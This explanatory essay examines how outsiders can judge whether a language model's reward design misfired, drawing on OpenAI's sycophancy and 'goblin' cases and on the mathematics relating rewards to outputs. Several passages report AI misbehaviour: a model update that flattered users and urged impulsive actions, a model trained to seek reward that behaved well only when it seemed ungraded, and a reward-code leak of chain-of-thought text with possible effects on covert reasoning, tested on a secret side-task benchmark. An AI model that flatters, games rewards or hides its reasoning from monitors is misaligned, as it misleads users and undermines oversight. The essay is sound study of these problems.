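# Verifying from outside whether a language model's reward design misfired

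## Reward signals, and what an outsider can see

Large language models get much of their manner from reward signals, which are scores given to their answers during training. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers rarely publish their reward signals, so when a model picks up an odd habit, such as overusing one metaphor or readily agreeing with whatever the user claims, outsiders may suspect that a reward went wrong but cannot check directly. They see only the model's answers, and the habit could have started at several points in the long process that produced them.

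OpenAI has twice used its own records to explain such a habit. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made the model flatter and appease its users, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers the model's growing use of goblins in its metaphors. Both also describe how the company trains its models.

### From base model to product

The developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has not yet been trained to answer a question rather than follow it with similar questions. It already has verbal habits from the text it was trained on.

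Everything after that is post-training. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. People write some of the examples and existing models write others, so one model's mannerisms can pass to the next with no reward involved at that step.

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from scores on its own answers instead of imitating examples. The model receives a prompt and writes answers, known as rollouts. The training software scores them and then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that higher-scoring answers become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score usually covers the whole answer, so any feature that tends to appear in high-scoring answers can become more frequent along with the quality the designers wanted, even if nobody has noticed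 it.

Developers can score a model's answers in several ways. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run the model's code against a set of tests. These checks are easy to run but crude. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a solution the model worked out and one it copied from a leaked answer key. For helpfulness or tone, which no simple program can check, developers use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people or a written standard would prefer. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, and they reflect the tastes of the people whose choices it learned from. Users can also provide a signal by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave.

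Developers may reuse some rollouts as example answers in later fine-tuning, or as data about which of two answers is better. OpenAI describes how this can create a loop. A rewarded style brings a verbal tic with it, the tic becomes more common in the rollouts, and fine-tuning on those rollouts makes the model even more likely to produce it. This makes causes harder to trace, because a habit in today's model may come from a reward that the developer used to train an earlier model and has since removed. In that case, the habit came from both the fine-tuning data and the reward.

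Developers also repeat the whole sequence. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. Each update included new post-training and often many small adjustments that the company had tested separately.

The product layer sits between the finished weights and the user. It includes the system prompt (instructions that the developer or a business customer places before the user's message, often hidden from the user), stored memories of earlier conversations, routing between models, safety filters, and settings for how much the model reasons. Changes to this layer can alter behaviour within hours without changing the weights. When GPT-4o's flattery became obvious in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce it, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The company also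 saw stored memory make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the weighting matters as much as the signals

A developer may use many reward signals at once, but the training step needs a single number for each answer. The simplest way to get one is a weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ...

Here r1, r2 and so on are the scores from the separate signals, and w1, w2 and so on set how much each one counts. The designers choose these few weights, which are unrelated to the model's own weights. OpenAI has not published its formula, which may be more complicated, but it does state that both the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour at the end of training. In the sum, changing either one can change the total reward.

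Suppose r1 is a reward model's quality score and r2 predicts whether a user will click thumbs-up. A user has shared a weak business plan, and the language model writes one frank rollout and one flattering one. The numbers are invented.

| Rollout | r1 (quality) | r2 (thumbs-up) | R with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | R with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
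| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training pushes the model towards frankness with the first pair of weights and towards flattery with the second. The switch happens when w1 falls below 0.625. Both signals stay the same, and a designer who inspected each one alone might find nothing wrong.

OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, even though it had access to its own records.

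How much each signal mattered depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight, so even a published list of weights would not be enough to determine it. For example, the quality signal r1 might give nearly every answer a score between 0.78 and 0.80, while the thumbs-up signal r2 ranges from 0 to 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, r1 can then shift the total by at most 0.018 between those answers and r2 by as much as 0.1, so the signal with the smaller weight decides most comparisons. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly also keep the model from drifting too far from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before that stage, so R is not the only influence.

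### What counts as a misfire

A reward misfire occurs when a reward signal favours something its designers did not intend and the model learns it. If user clicks favour agreeable answers but a stronger signal outweighs them, the model does not learn to flatter users, so the flaw in the click signal is not a misfire.

A habit visible in a model's answers does not by itself show whether a reward caused it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra may use recurring phrases across sessions, but gives no cause. Google similarly offers developers a ready-made system instruction to try if Gemini 3.5 Flash shows signs of sycophancy, without explaining where the sycophancy would come from. Either habit could come from a reward, the example answers used in fine-tuning, or the text that the base model learned from.

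Some behaviour that annoys users is what the designers wanted. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question when the user expected it to carry on, and explains this as a result of designing the model to be a better collaborator. If a reward produced that behaviour, the reward worked. A user who finds it maddening is objecting to the company's aims, and evidence about the training would not show a misfire. Cases are harder to classify when designers want some questions and get far too many, as may happen.

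Calling a behavior a misfire requires knowing both what the designers intended and what the model does. Sometimes the intention is public. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a published document supported OpenAI's statement that the flattery was unintended. Usually no such document covers stranger habits, such as mentioning goblins, because nobody thinks to write rules about them in advance.

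### Levels of access

What an outsider can find out depends on their access to the system. Someone with only the chat window can type prompts and read answers, but the whole product layer is in place and most of it is hidden.

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. A tester can then write the system prompt, leave out the chat app's memory and hidden instructions, and send thousands of prompts. Testers could once also rely on a few other controls: temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token; top_p, which restricts that choice to the most likely tokens; and prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer for it to continue.

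Developers of the leading commercial models have largely withdrawn these controls. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol allows. Some smaller models in the family do allow it, but the tester is then studying the model with its reasoning switched off, which may not be how the habit arose in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit the sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2, and the API rejects prefilled answers. Google tells customers to remove sampling settings and prefilled answers from requests to Gemini 4. All three companies still offer the effort setting. Without a temperature control, a tester cannot reduce the randomness, so the only way to learn how often a habit occurs is to send the same prompt many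 times and count.

Token probabilities would save much of that counting. For each token in an answer, the API returns the probability the model gave it and the probabilities of the main alternatives. A tester could see that "goblin" had a 2 per cent chance at some point in a sentence where it did not appear, without having to estimate that figure from hundreds of repeated answers. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature for Gemini on Google's cloud platform as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. That overstates what the feature does, since a probability shows how likely a word was, not why the model chose it, but it still gave testers more information than the text alone.

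In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that this was intended for the 3.x models. Since September 2026, Google has also limited the 2.5 models in its Gemini API to existing users. The OpenAI rule that restricts temperature also bars requests for token probabilities, so they are unavailable for GPT-6 Astra. For Claude, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the request for them as "ignored" in the interface that accepts OpenAI-style requests.

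A person who has the weights can run the model without the company's product layer, read every token probability, examine the network's internal activity and train the model further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI's reference page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists fine-tuning as not supported, so customers cannot retrain the model through the API either. It also lists a single snapshot, or fixed version, so there is no earlier GPT-6 Astra to compare it with.

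The deepest level of access is to training records, which include the reward signals and their weights, the rollouts with their scores, and the fine-tuning data. OpenAI used such records to trace the goblins. It compared rollouts that contained the creature words with rollouts for the same task that did not, and checked which reward signal scored the first group higher. These companies don't include such records in the access they sell to ordinary customers, so the public learns only what a company chooses to publish.

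### Three questions to keep apart

Suspicions about rewards tend to run three questions together, and each needs its own evidence.

A few striking screenshots show that a model can produce a certain answer, but not that it does so more often than it did last month, than other models do, or than a person would when writing about the same thing. To establish that the behaviour is real, an outsider has to count how often it occurs and compare that count with a baseline. API access is often enough for both.

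Sending the same prompts through the chat app and the API helps show whether a behavior comes from the model or the product layer, but an API has a product layer too. On October 8, 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A tester who kept using the old name might have recorded a sudden change of character that was not caused by new training of the model under test. Anthropic lets customers send requests that Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters block to another Claude model. The default effort is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so a comparison that doesn't set it explicitly varies both the model and the effort level.

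How a company fixes a fault is poor evidence of whether its reward design misfired. OpenAI first responded to its model's flattery by changing the system prompt, but later blamed the problem mainly on changes in training.

**Which training step produced the habit?** The cause could be the base model's training text, the example answers, a faulty reward signal, a bad weighting of individually sound reward signals, or rollouts recycled from an earlier model. This question makes sense only after the other two have established that the habit exists and that a hidden instruction didn't cause it. Anyone who suspects the reward needs an answer to this question, but chat and API access give an outsider less evidence on it than on the other two.

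## Two misfires that OpenAI traced from the inside

OpenAI explained the goblins much more fully than the flattery. It pointed to one reward signal for the goblins and gave some figures, but its published diagnosis of the flattery was hedged and included no measurements from training.

### The goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

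GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, brought a bigger rise in mentions of creatures, and this time staff noticed that they clustered under one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. The system prompt for this personality, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

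OpenAI accepted that the Nerdy prompt explained part of the pattern, because the prompt asked for whimsy. It also took the clustering under Nerdy as evidence that the model wasn't just repeating an internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, since the internet could have supplied the word and the reward could then have made it common. Another weakness is that slang from the training text would cluster under Nerdy too, because a prompt asking for a playful nerd would draw out playful nerds' slang wherever the model had learned it. The growth from one release to the next is better evidence, because a prompt that stays the same cannot explain a rise. It led OpenAI to suspect the training that taught the model to follow personality instructions.

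To test the suspicion, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare the scores of rollouts with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" on the same task. If the tasks had differed, higher scores might only have meant that the words appeared more often on tasks where every answer scores well. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. It scored the answers with the creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

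That percentage counts datasets. OpenAI did not say how much higher the scores were, and a tiny average advantage would count the same as a large one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the word, since an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. To test whether the word itself raised the score, OpenAI would have had to replace "goblin" with a plain word in a finished rollout and score it again. It reported no such test. This hardly matters for the diagnosis, since training would make the word more frequent either way. It matters more for the repair, because if the reward favoured a whimsical style in general, it could still encourage some other tic after the creatures were removed.

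The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in place, yet goblins also appeared in answers without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. (In invented numbers, one might go from 10 in a thousand answers to 50 while the other went from 1 to 5.) The company concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. This is plausible because the same weights produce the answers under every prompt, so an adjustment made under one prompt can alter answers under the rest. But a second cause acting on both conditions, such as another reward that slightly favoured the same words, would also raise both rates together. Only one signal stood out in the audit, which makes a second cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

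OpenAI then searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words, as one would expect if rewarded rollouts had been reused as training data. The search also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which OpenAI classed as similar tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Employees trying it in Codex noticed immediately, so the company added an instruction there forbidding talk of such creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports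 that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, earlier in the same week that the company published its explanation.

### The flattering update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached all users on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In this case OpenAI knew from the start which update to suspect, so it investigated what had gone into that update and why nobody had stopped it.

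The pre-launch tests had mostly gone well. OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, then an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their response with the response to the old one. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. None of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

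The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had added a reward signal based on the same kind of click. If training had taught the model to get more thumbs-up clicks by agreeing with people, that agreement would also have improved its test results.

A similar difficulty affects OpenAI's statement that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI relies on this statement to explain the sycophancy as the result of the changes in combination. But the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so a single change could have made the model noticeably more flattering and still have looked beneficial. The combination may have caused the sycophancy, or one change may have caused most of it without being noticed.

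OpenAI's explanation became more specific within days. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It mentioned that the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models. The longer account of 2 May said the update had added a signal based on those clicks, and suggested for the first time that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal rewards or how much of its influence it had lost.

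OpenAI words the longer account cautiously throughout. It calls the account an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" amplifying the shift. This caution suits the evidence. Users got more balanced answers when OpenAI went back to the previous GPT-4o, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show which change or combination of changes was responsible. OpenAI named three changes (user feedback, memory and fresher data), which alone can be switched on or off in eight combinations, and said there were others. If it still had the versions it had used to test changes singly, it could have measured sycophancy in each of them, but it did not report doing so.

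### What each step required

Outsiders could have taken some of these steps themselves. The table sets out the record that each one needed.

| Case | Step | Record needed | Could an outsider have done it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goblins | Count the words in each release | Dated answers from each model | Yes, with enough answers |
| Goblins | Connect them with Nerdy | Answers sorted by personality | Partly: anyone could select Nerdy and count, but only OpenAI knew its share of traffic |
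| Goblins | Compare reward scores | Rollouts and their scores on each signal | No |
| Goblins | Follow the words through training | Answers sampled at successive points in training | No |
| Goblins | Look for recycled tics | Fine-tuning data | No |
| Flattery | Notice the change | Answers from before and after the update | Yes, and users did |
| Flattery | Connect it with the update | Release dates and both versions of the model | Partly: the timing was suggestive, but only OpenAI could put the old model back |
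| Flattery | Review the pre-launch tests | Evaluation and A/B results, testers' comments | No |
| Flattery | List what had changed | Training configuration | No |
| Flattery | Judge that the primary reward had lost influence | Scores and weights of the signals before and after | No |

OpenAI did not give the basis for its judgement about the primary reward, so the last row lists what such a judgement would require. For every row marked "No", the public can rely only on OpenAI's own account.

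Outsiders were able to measure the misfire in the first row. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written the day after the Codex instruction began to circulate on Twitter, quotes a statement from LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. LM Arena had plotted creature words in its own traffic across the GPT models and found the increase there too. It added no anti-gremlin instruction, so it was measuring the models without the line that suppressed the habit in Codex. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without that line, so any customer could see how much of the behaviour it suppressed.

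### An outsider's wrong turn

The same post shows how easily a sensible outsider can get the cause wrong. It describes about an hour of tests that put questions to five GPT models through the API, ten times each, with and without the Codex system prompt. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", it never chose "goblin", whereas GPT-5.2 chose it in eight of ten answers without a system prompt. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblins in a hundred answers, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-5.1.

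The author concluded from this that the evidence was against an artefact of training on human feedback, which should have shown up in these tests, and leaned towards a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI later attributed the habit to a reward. The tests had asked for the word directly or invited talk of fantasy, but the habit was to slip creatures into metaphors about other things. Ten answers were also very few, since a tic that appears in one answer in 200 will be absent from ten answers about 95 per cent of the time. One commenter, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that the goblins were welcome, got goblins and tiny hats every other turn in that conversation.

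*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected a wide range of guesses. One was that a few human raters had a taste for goblins. Another was that a great deal of reinforcement learning on code might have taught the model engineers' talk of "cursed" behaviour. A third was that goblins gave the model a safe way to reason about cheating on its rewards. All the guesses fitted the screenshots. The guess about raters was close to OpenAI's explanation, since both involve misplaced approval during training, but OpenAI never said whether human raters had any part in the Nerdy reward.

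### Doubts about the goblin story

Goblins and gremlins appeared in some users' chats long before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a search of the author's own chats found "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and then often in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appeared on 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o, though that conversation no longer loads. The author suspects that the words came from posts on Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins, and notes that they seem to appear in casual conversation. OpenAI reportedly made deals for both sites' data in 2024, but Ace Linguist could not establish when any of it entered training and treats the idea as a guess.

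These sightings are largely compatible with OpenAI's account, since the company allowed that the habit may have started before November 2025. Reinforcement learning can only score answers that the model writes, so the word must already have been appearing for a reward to favour it. The sightings suggest that the Nerdy reward explains the word's increase but not its origin. A steep rise in "gremlin" in spring 2025, before any Nerdy training, would be a bigger problem for OpenAI's account because it would have to have another cause. One person's chats cannot show whether that happened, and OpenAI did not say when it first used the Nerdy reward.

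The figures for separate personalities are harder to explain. The newsletter article *ChatGPT goblins*, from Learn AI Repeat, reports that goblin mentions rose by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Newswav's *ChatGPT is obsessed with goblins and it could be a problem* gives nearly 4,000 per cent for Nerdy. The newsletter also reports increases of 737 per cent for Quirky, 265 per cent for Friendly and 64 per cent for the default personality, and declines for Efficient and Professional. Yet OpenAI reported that during training the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If that pattern had carried over to the product, default answers would have contained about forty times as many goblin mentions as before, but they contained less than twice as many.

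Both sets of figures can be right. OpenAI sampled a model during training, while the personality figures compare two releases in public use, where people ask different things. Later training may have made the tic less common in ordinary conversation, and an instruction to be efficient discourages metaphor. But a 64 per cent rise is small enough that an unrelated difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could explain it. The evidence that the Nerdy reward increased mentions of goblins is therefore much stronger under the Nerdy personality than elsewhere.

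OpenAI also gave no absolute rates in its text. A rise of 175 per cent could take a word from 4 answers in a thousand to 11, or from 4 in a million to 11, and a user would notice only the first. The omissions andreea lists also include confidence intervals, the kinds of task involved, and the share of the fine-tuning data that models had written. OpenAI did not separate the effects of the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the recycled data, or say whether the Nerdy reward came from a reward model trained on human choices or from another language model acting as judge.

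andreea also goes back to the complaint that started it all. Users had objected to overfamiliarity, and OpenAI explained goblins. The creatures were easy to count with a word search, whereas a change in how often the model paid compliments or adopted a mentor's tone would have been much harder to measure. If the Nerdy reward encouraged a whole manner, the goblins may be the part of it that a search could find.

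Evidence from later models has not resolved these doubts. OpenAI's figures end with GPT-5.5, whose training began before the company found the cause, so readers cannot tell from them whether the repair worked. In its guide for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still warns developers about recurring phrases, which suggests that verbal tics in general persisted after the repair.

### Retraining without the suspect reward

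The most direct way to test a training explanation is to train the model again with the suspected cause removed and everything else unchanged. For the goblins, OpenAI would start from the same reference model, use the same prompts, fine-tuning data and other rewards, and leave out only the Nerdy reward. It would then count goblins in both models' outputs. Because training involves chance, it would ideally run each version several times. OpenAI reported no such experiment for either case.

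The repair cannot stand in for it, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together. Let g(R, D) be the rate of goblins in a finished model, where R is 1 if training used the Nerdy reward and 0 if it did not, and D is 1 if the fine-tuning data still contained the unwanted creatures and 0 if OpenAI had filtered them out. The repair goes from g(1, 1) to g(0, 0), and the difference has two parts:

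g(1, 1) − g(0, 0) = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] + [g(0, 1) − g(0, 0)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of removing the reward without changing the data, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of then cleaning the data. Suppose the full repair cut goblins from 10 per thousand answers to 1. Separating the two effects would require training a model without the reward on the unfiltered data. If that model produced 2 goblins per thousand answers, removing the reward would account for 8 of the 9 eliminated. If it produced 9, cleaning the data would account for 8.

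GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality and had more goblins anyway, but it can't substitute for the experiment because withdrawing a personality from the menu doesn't necessarily remove its reward from training. OpenAI did not say whether the Nerdy reward had played any part in training GPT-5.5, so the model's goblins could have come from the reward, from fine-tuning data full of goblins, or from both.

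Recycled data also complicate the retraining test. If earlier models learned the tic from the reward and then wrote some of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, dropping the reward from GPT-5.5's training would leave those examples in place. GPT-5.5 might keep mentioning goblins even though the reward was the original cause. A full test would have to start with a model that had never received the reward and use it to generate new fine-tuning data.

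If OpenAI retrained GPT-4o without the thumbs signal and the sycophancy disappeared, the company would know that the signal had mattered, but not how. The signal may have rewarded agreement directly, or it may have diluted the primary reward. Another run that kept the thumbs signal but gave the primary reward more weight would show whether the added weight was enough to prevent the sycophancy. Runs that left out the memory changes or the fresher data would test the rest of OpenAI's explanation.

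All this takes computing time and staff, which is a fair reason not to do it for every verbal tic, but developers do run similar experiments. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward, to see how far the tendency would spread. The retrained model pursued high scores in situations beyond those it had trained on, but looked fairly well behaved where nothing suggested it was being graded. Anthropic's experiment added a training pressure, whereas the goblin test would remove one. Both need a snapshot from partway through training and the means to continue training it, which no customer has for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

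### A training error that users could not see

The goblins and gross flattery came to light because people noticed them. Anthropic has disclosed an error in its reward code that produced nothing comparable for users to notice. The error involved the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic generally tries to keep this text away from the code and models that compute rewards. If training scored the reasoning, a model could learn to write reasoning that looks good, and the text would become less useful for checking what the model is doing.

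In April 2026, Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reported that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the chain of thought also reached preference models, a kind of reward model. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The problem came back in later models. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 report estimated similar leaks in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

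It is unknown whether the April case was a reward misfire. The reward code had access to something its designers meant to keep from it, but that alone does not show that the code favoured a particular kind of reasoning or that the model learned one. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

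Anthropic's tests did not settle what effect the error had. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not harm its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in odd wording there. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without being caught, the success rate in runs with long chains of thought rose from about zero in earlier models to about 3.8 per cent. The error might have contributed to that rise, or Mythos Preview might just be more capable. Anthropic did not attribute it to either. A customer who noticed slightly less candid reasoning would have even less evidence, and no reason to suspect a fault in the reward code.

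Someone with access to the training system could have found the fault fairly easily. Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward would probably have been enough, provided the reader knew what to look for. If 8 per cent of inputs contain reasoning text, the chance that none of the 100 samples does is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in a finished rollout and computing the reward again. If the score changed by more than its usual random variation, that would show that the reward depends on the reasoning.

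Reading samples is much less likely to reveal rare faults. A separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6 exposed reasoning text in fewer than one sample in 10,000, mostly near the end of training. A reader of 100 random samples would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

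## Why a model's answers do not reveal its reward

Redwood Research's proposed checks start from the reward's inputs and scores. An outsider has neither, and must infer what training rewarded from what the model writes. For an idealised version of reinforcement learning, a short formula relates the model's outputs to the reward and shows which numbers the outsider lacks.

### From reward to answers

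Idealised training balances a high reward against drift from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the quantity that training maximises as

average reward − β × drift

The average covers the training prompts and the model's answers to them. Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the reference model. For each answer the model gives, the divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model, then averages these logarithms. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily training penalizes drift.

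The model that does best by this measure has a known form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

trained(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and trained(y | x) is the same probability after reinforcement learning. R(x, y) is the total reward for that answer. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Each extra β of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to any other answer by exp(1), or about 2.7.

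A small example shows why training stops where it does. Suppose the reference model can give only two answers to a prompt, a plain one and one with a creature metaphor, and gives the metaphor 10 per cent of the time. The reward for the metaphor is 2.2β higher. Raising its rate to 50 per cent increases the average reward by 0.88β and adds a drift penalty of 0.51β, for a net gain of 0.37β. This is the largest possible net gain, as the formula predicts, and at 40 or 60 per cent it would be only 0.35β.

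The reward gap in the example, 2.2β, shrinks with the drift penalty β. With β at 0.04, the gap is less than 0.09, which a designer reading scores on a scale from 0 to 1 could easily overlook. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the ideal model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model could give.

### Running the formula backwards

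Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

R(x, y) = β·log(trained(y | x)/ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues use this inversion to train a model directly on people's choices between answers, without building a separate reward model. It also seems to let an outsider recover the reward just by measuring how many times more likely each answer became after training and multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by β.

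The last term is an obstacle, though a mild one. Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it disappears when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's:

R(x, a) − R(x, b) = β × [log(trained(a | x)/trained(b | x)) − log(ref(a | x)/ref(b | x))]

An outsider cannot use a model's answers to compare rewards between prompts. If a developer added five points to every answer about cooking, the ideal trained model would be exactly the same, so its answers cannot show whether the reward scored cooking answers above tax answers. This hardly matters to someone asking about a verbal habit, who wants to know whether the reward scored one way of answering a question above another way of answering the same question.

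The reference model is the serious obstacle. Suppose an outsider finds that a model gives the plain answer and the creature metaphor half the time each. What that implies about the reward depends on how often the reference model used the metaphor:

| Metaphor rate in the reference model | Metaphor rate now | Implied reward for metaphor minus plain | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | +2.2β | The reward favoured metaphors |
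| 50% | 50% | 0 | The reward had no effect on them |
| 90% | 50% | −2.2β | The reward pushed against metaphors |

A user would see the same answers in all three cases. The first row fits a reward misfire if the designers did not want the metaphors. In the last row, the metaphors came from the base model's text or from fine-tuning, and the reward was removing them.

The reference rate cannot be identified from the model's answers, however many are collected. With a million answers, we could estimate the current rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but we would know no more about the reference rate than before.

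The problem does not depend on the choice of numbers either. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that penalised reinforcement learning leads exactly to a chosen target if the reward for each answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its reference probability. An outsider can therefore pick any reference model that could have produced every observed answer, and there will be a reward that leads from that model to the observed behaviour.

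The answers may not even show that reinforcement learning took place. A product could draw several answers from a model without that training and display the one that a scorer rates highest, a method called best-of-n. If the scorer gives metaphors the highest scores and the model writes them 10 per cent of the time, displaying the top-scoring answer of seven produces a metaphor 52 per cent of the time. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives a case in which best-of-n and penalised training produce exactly the same distribution. In that case, the answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale and the reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's position on it. With a finite list of answers, that reward no longer gives an exact match, but the one constructed in the previous paragraph does.

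### A known total still hides the faulty part

An outsider who learned the reference rate and β (taken here as 1 for simplicity) could conclude that the total reward favoured metaphors by 2.2. But that total is a weighted sum of separate signals, and many combinations of signals and weights would produce it.

Suppose the developer used a personality signal and a quality signal. The personality signal might have contributed +3.0 and the quality signal −0.8, in which case the quality signal correctly penalized metaphors but the personality signal outweighed it. Or the personality signal might have contributed nothing and the quality signal +2.2, because the people whose choices trained the quality model liked whimsy.

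The two cases call for different repairs. In the 3.0 − 0.8 case, removing the personality signal would lower the metaphor rate from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is below the reference model's 10 per cent. In the 0 + 2.2 case, removing it would change nothing. An outsider who had recovered the total exactly still could not tell from it which case applied.

The total also would not show what earned the 2.2. As in OpenAI's goblin audit, it may have been something that accompanies the metaphors, such as a friendlier opening.

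### What the general theory adds

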